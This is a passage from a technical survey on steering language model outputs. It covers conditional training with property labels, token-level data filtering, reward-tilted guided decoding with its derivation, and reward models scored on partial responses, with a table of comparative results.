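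The objection is that a model trained on labelled bad text can still produce it. Yang and colleagues warn that a malicious user could request a harmful reward. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the bad labels from the model before release, but acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that would elicit bad output. Models trained with conditional training resisted these attacks far better than models trained the ordinary way, but the attacks were still becoming more effective after ten rounds.

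Deletion can be the better choice when the danger lies in specialized knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed tokens about medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. For their largest models, this was equivalent to cutting training compute on that subject 7,000-fold. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats also gave lasting protection, but notes that filtering has worked less well against toxicity and compliance with harmful requests. It suggests that filtering works better when the behaviour requires precise knowledge. Insulting someone does not, so a model can easily relearn it.

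### When the prompt competes with the label

An ordinary language model has to infer what kind of text it is writing. If f stands for a property such as tone, its next-token probabilities are

p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text).

Whoever writes the text can therefore change the model's estimate of f. In theory, supplying f as a label removes the second factor, but in practice the label may still have little effect on a network's output, because during training it improves predictions only when it contains information that the preceding text lacks.

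Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, tried to strengthen the label's influence in two ways. They spliced together pieces of different documents, so that the preceding text predicts less of what follows and the model has to rely on the label. They also processed the labels in a separate network, which the text-generating network can read but not alter. Their labels cover 844 properties, and the developer can mark each as present or absent in the next stretch of text, so they don't have to choose one reward before pretraining.

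A 3-billion-parameter model with a separate channel for steering resisted adversarial prompts much better than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary model of similar size. It followed steering about as well, although it was trained on less than 5 percent as much data. In a comparison of 400-million-parameter models with the same training recipe, the separate channel improved both steering and resistance. The properties set through this channel describe content and are not themselves rewards, so the developer still has to find a combination that raises the reward.

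### Reweighting each token

A developer can also leave the model unlabelled and adjust its token probabilities during generation. The exact rule follows from the reward-tilted distribution. Let s be the text so far, v a possible next token, and

h(s) = E[exp(λ r(y)) | s],

where the average is over all finished texts y that the base model might write from s. Adding up p(y) · exp(λ r(y)) over every text that begins with s gives p(s) · h(s), so the tilted model begins with s with probability p(s) · h(s)/Z. Dividing this probability for s followed by v by the probability for s alone gives

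p_λ(v | s) = p(v | s) · h(sv)/h(s).

Each token's probability is multiplied by the average exponentiated reward of the completions that follow it. This average is the Doob h-function from image guidance, but no gradient is needed because there are only finitely many tokens to compare. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) writes the same rule with the exponential of a *value*, which equals (log h)/λ in the notation used here.

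The value differs from the expected reward. Suppose the next token is A or B with equal probability. After A, the reward is always 1. After B, it is 3 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.75. With λ = 1, h is 2.7 after A and 5.8 after B, so exact guidance chooses B 68 percent of the time. Guidance based on the expected rewards would choose B only 44 percent of the time. B is the better choice because exact guidance also tilts the later tokens, which makes the reward of 3 much more likely. Over the whole text, exact guidance gives an average reward of 2.09, compared with 1.70 when the expected reward is used for the first token and exact guidance afterwards.

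Computing h exactly means summing over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Practical methods therefore train a network to score unfinished text. Small errors matter because they add up over the text. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) shows that the KL divergence for a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so an average of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens.

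### Reward models trained on finished texts

Most reward models learn from people's choices between complete responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this training does not constrain the scores of partial responses. A reward model could rank complete responses perfectly and still give every partial response a score of 0, in which case guidance would have no effect until the last token.

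Rashid and colleagues also train the reward model on beginnings of responses, treating the beginning of a preferred response as better than an equally long beginning of a rejected one. With unlimited data, the difference between two such scores gives the probability that a response with one beginning is preferred to a response with the other. This is a meaningful forecast, but it differs from the value in the exact rule, and they show that the resulting sampler does not follow any single reward-tilted distribution.

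The table shows average rewards from a separate reward model that scored complete responses. The base models were GPT-2 Large for summaries, Llama 2 7B for dialogue, and Zephyr 7B for general requests. The standard errors are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Guidance, trained on complete texts | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
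| Guidance, trained on beginnings too | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not reported | not reported |

Summaries were the only task where training on beginnings clearly helped. Part of that gain came from sampling tokens, whereas the older method always picks the top-scoring one. When the new method also picked the top-scoring token, its reward was 2.06.

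Guidance roughly matched PPO on summaries without fine-tuning the language model. The comparison with DPO is less informative, because DPO did worse than the unsteered model on general requests, which suggests that the DPO model was poorly trained. Rashid and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal KL, so guidance may have moved either further from the base model than PPO did or less far.

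Guidance added 4.3 times the base model's generation compute for GPT-2 Large, but only 0.47 times for Llama 2, whose reward model was about 20 times smaller than the language model. Best-of-10 always adds 9 times the base model's compute. On summaries, guidance therefore matched the reward of best-of-10 with about half the compute. On dialogue, it used far less compute than best-of-10, but its reward was also much lower.

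Most of the extra computation comes from scoring every candidate token separately. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes a way to reduce this by scoring all the candidates in one pass with an approximate reward model. *SyRuP* (2026) considers only the base model's most probable tokens, which also helps keep the text fluent. To make models follow the developer's standing instructions, it combines a learned reward with the change in each token's score when those instructions replace neutral ones. This change resembles the score difference in classifier-free guidance.

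Guidance might not need to act on every token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning substantially changes a model's probabilities at only a small fraction of tokens, and that the performance gains depend on those tokens. A sampler that could identify them in advance could apply guidance only there.
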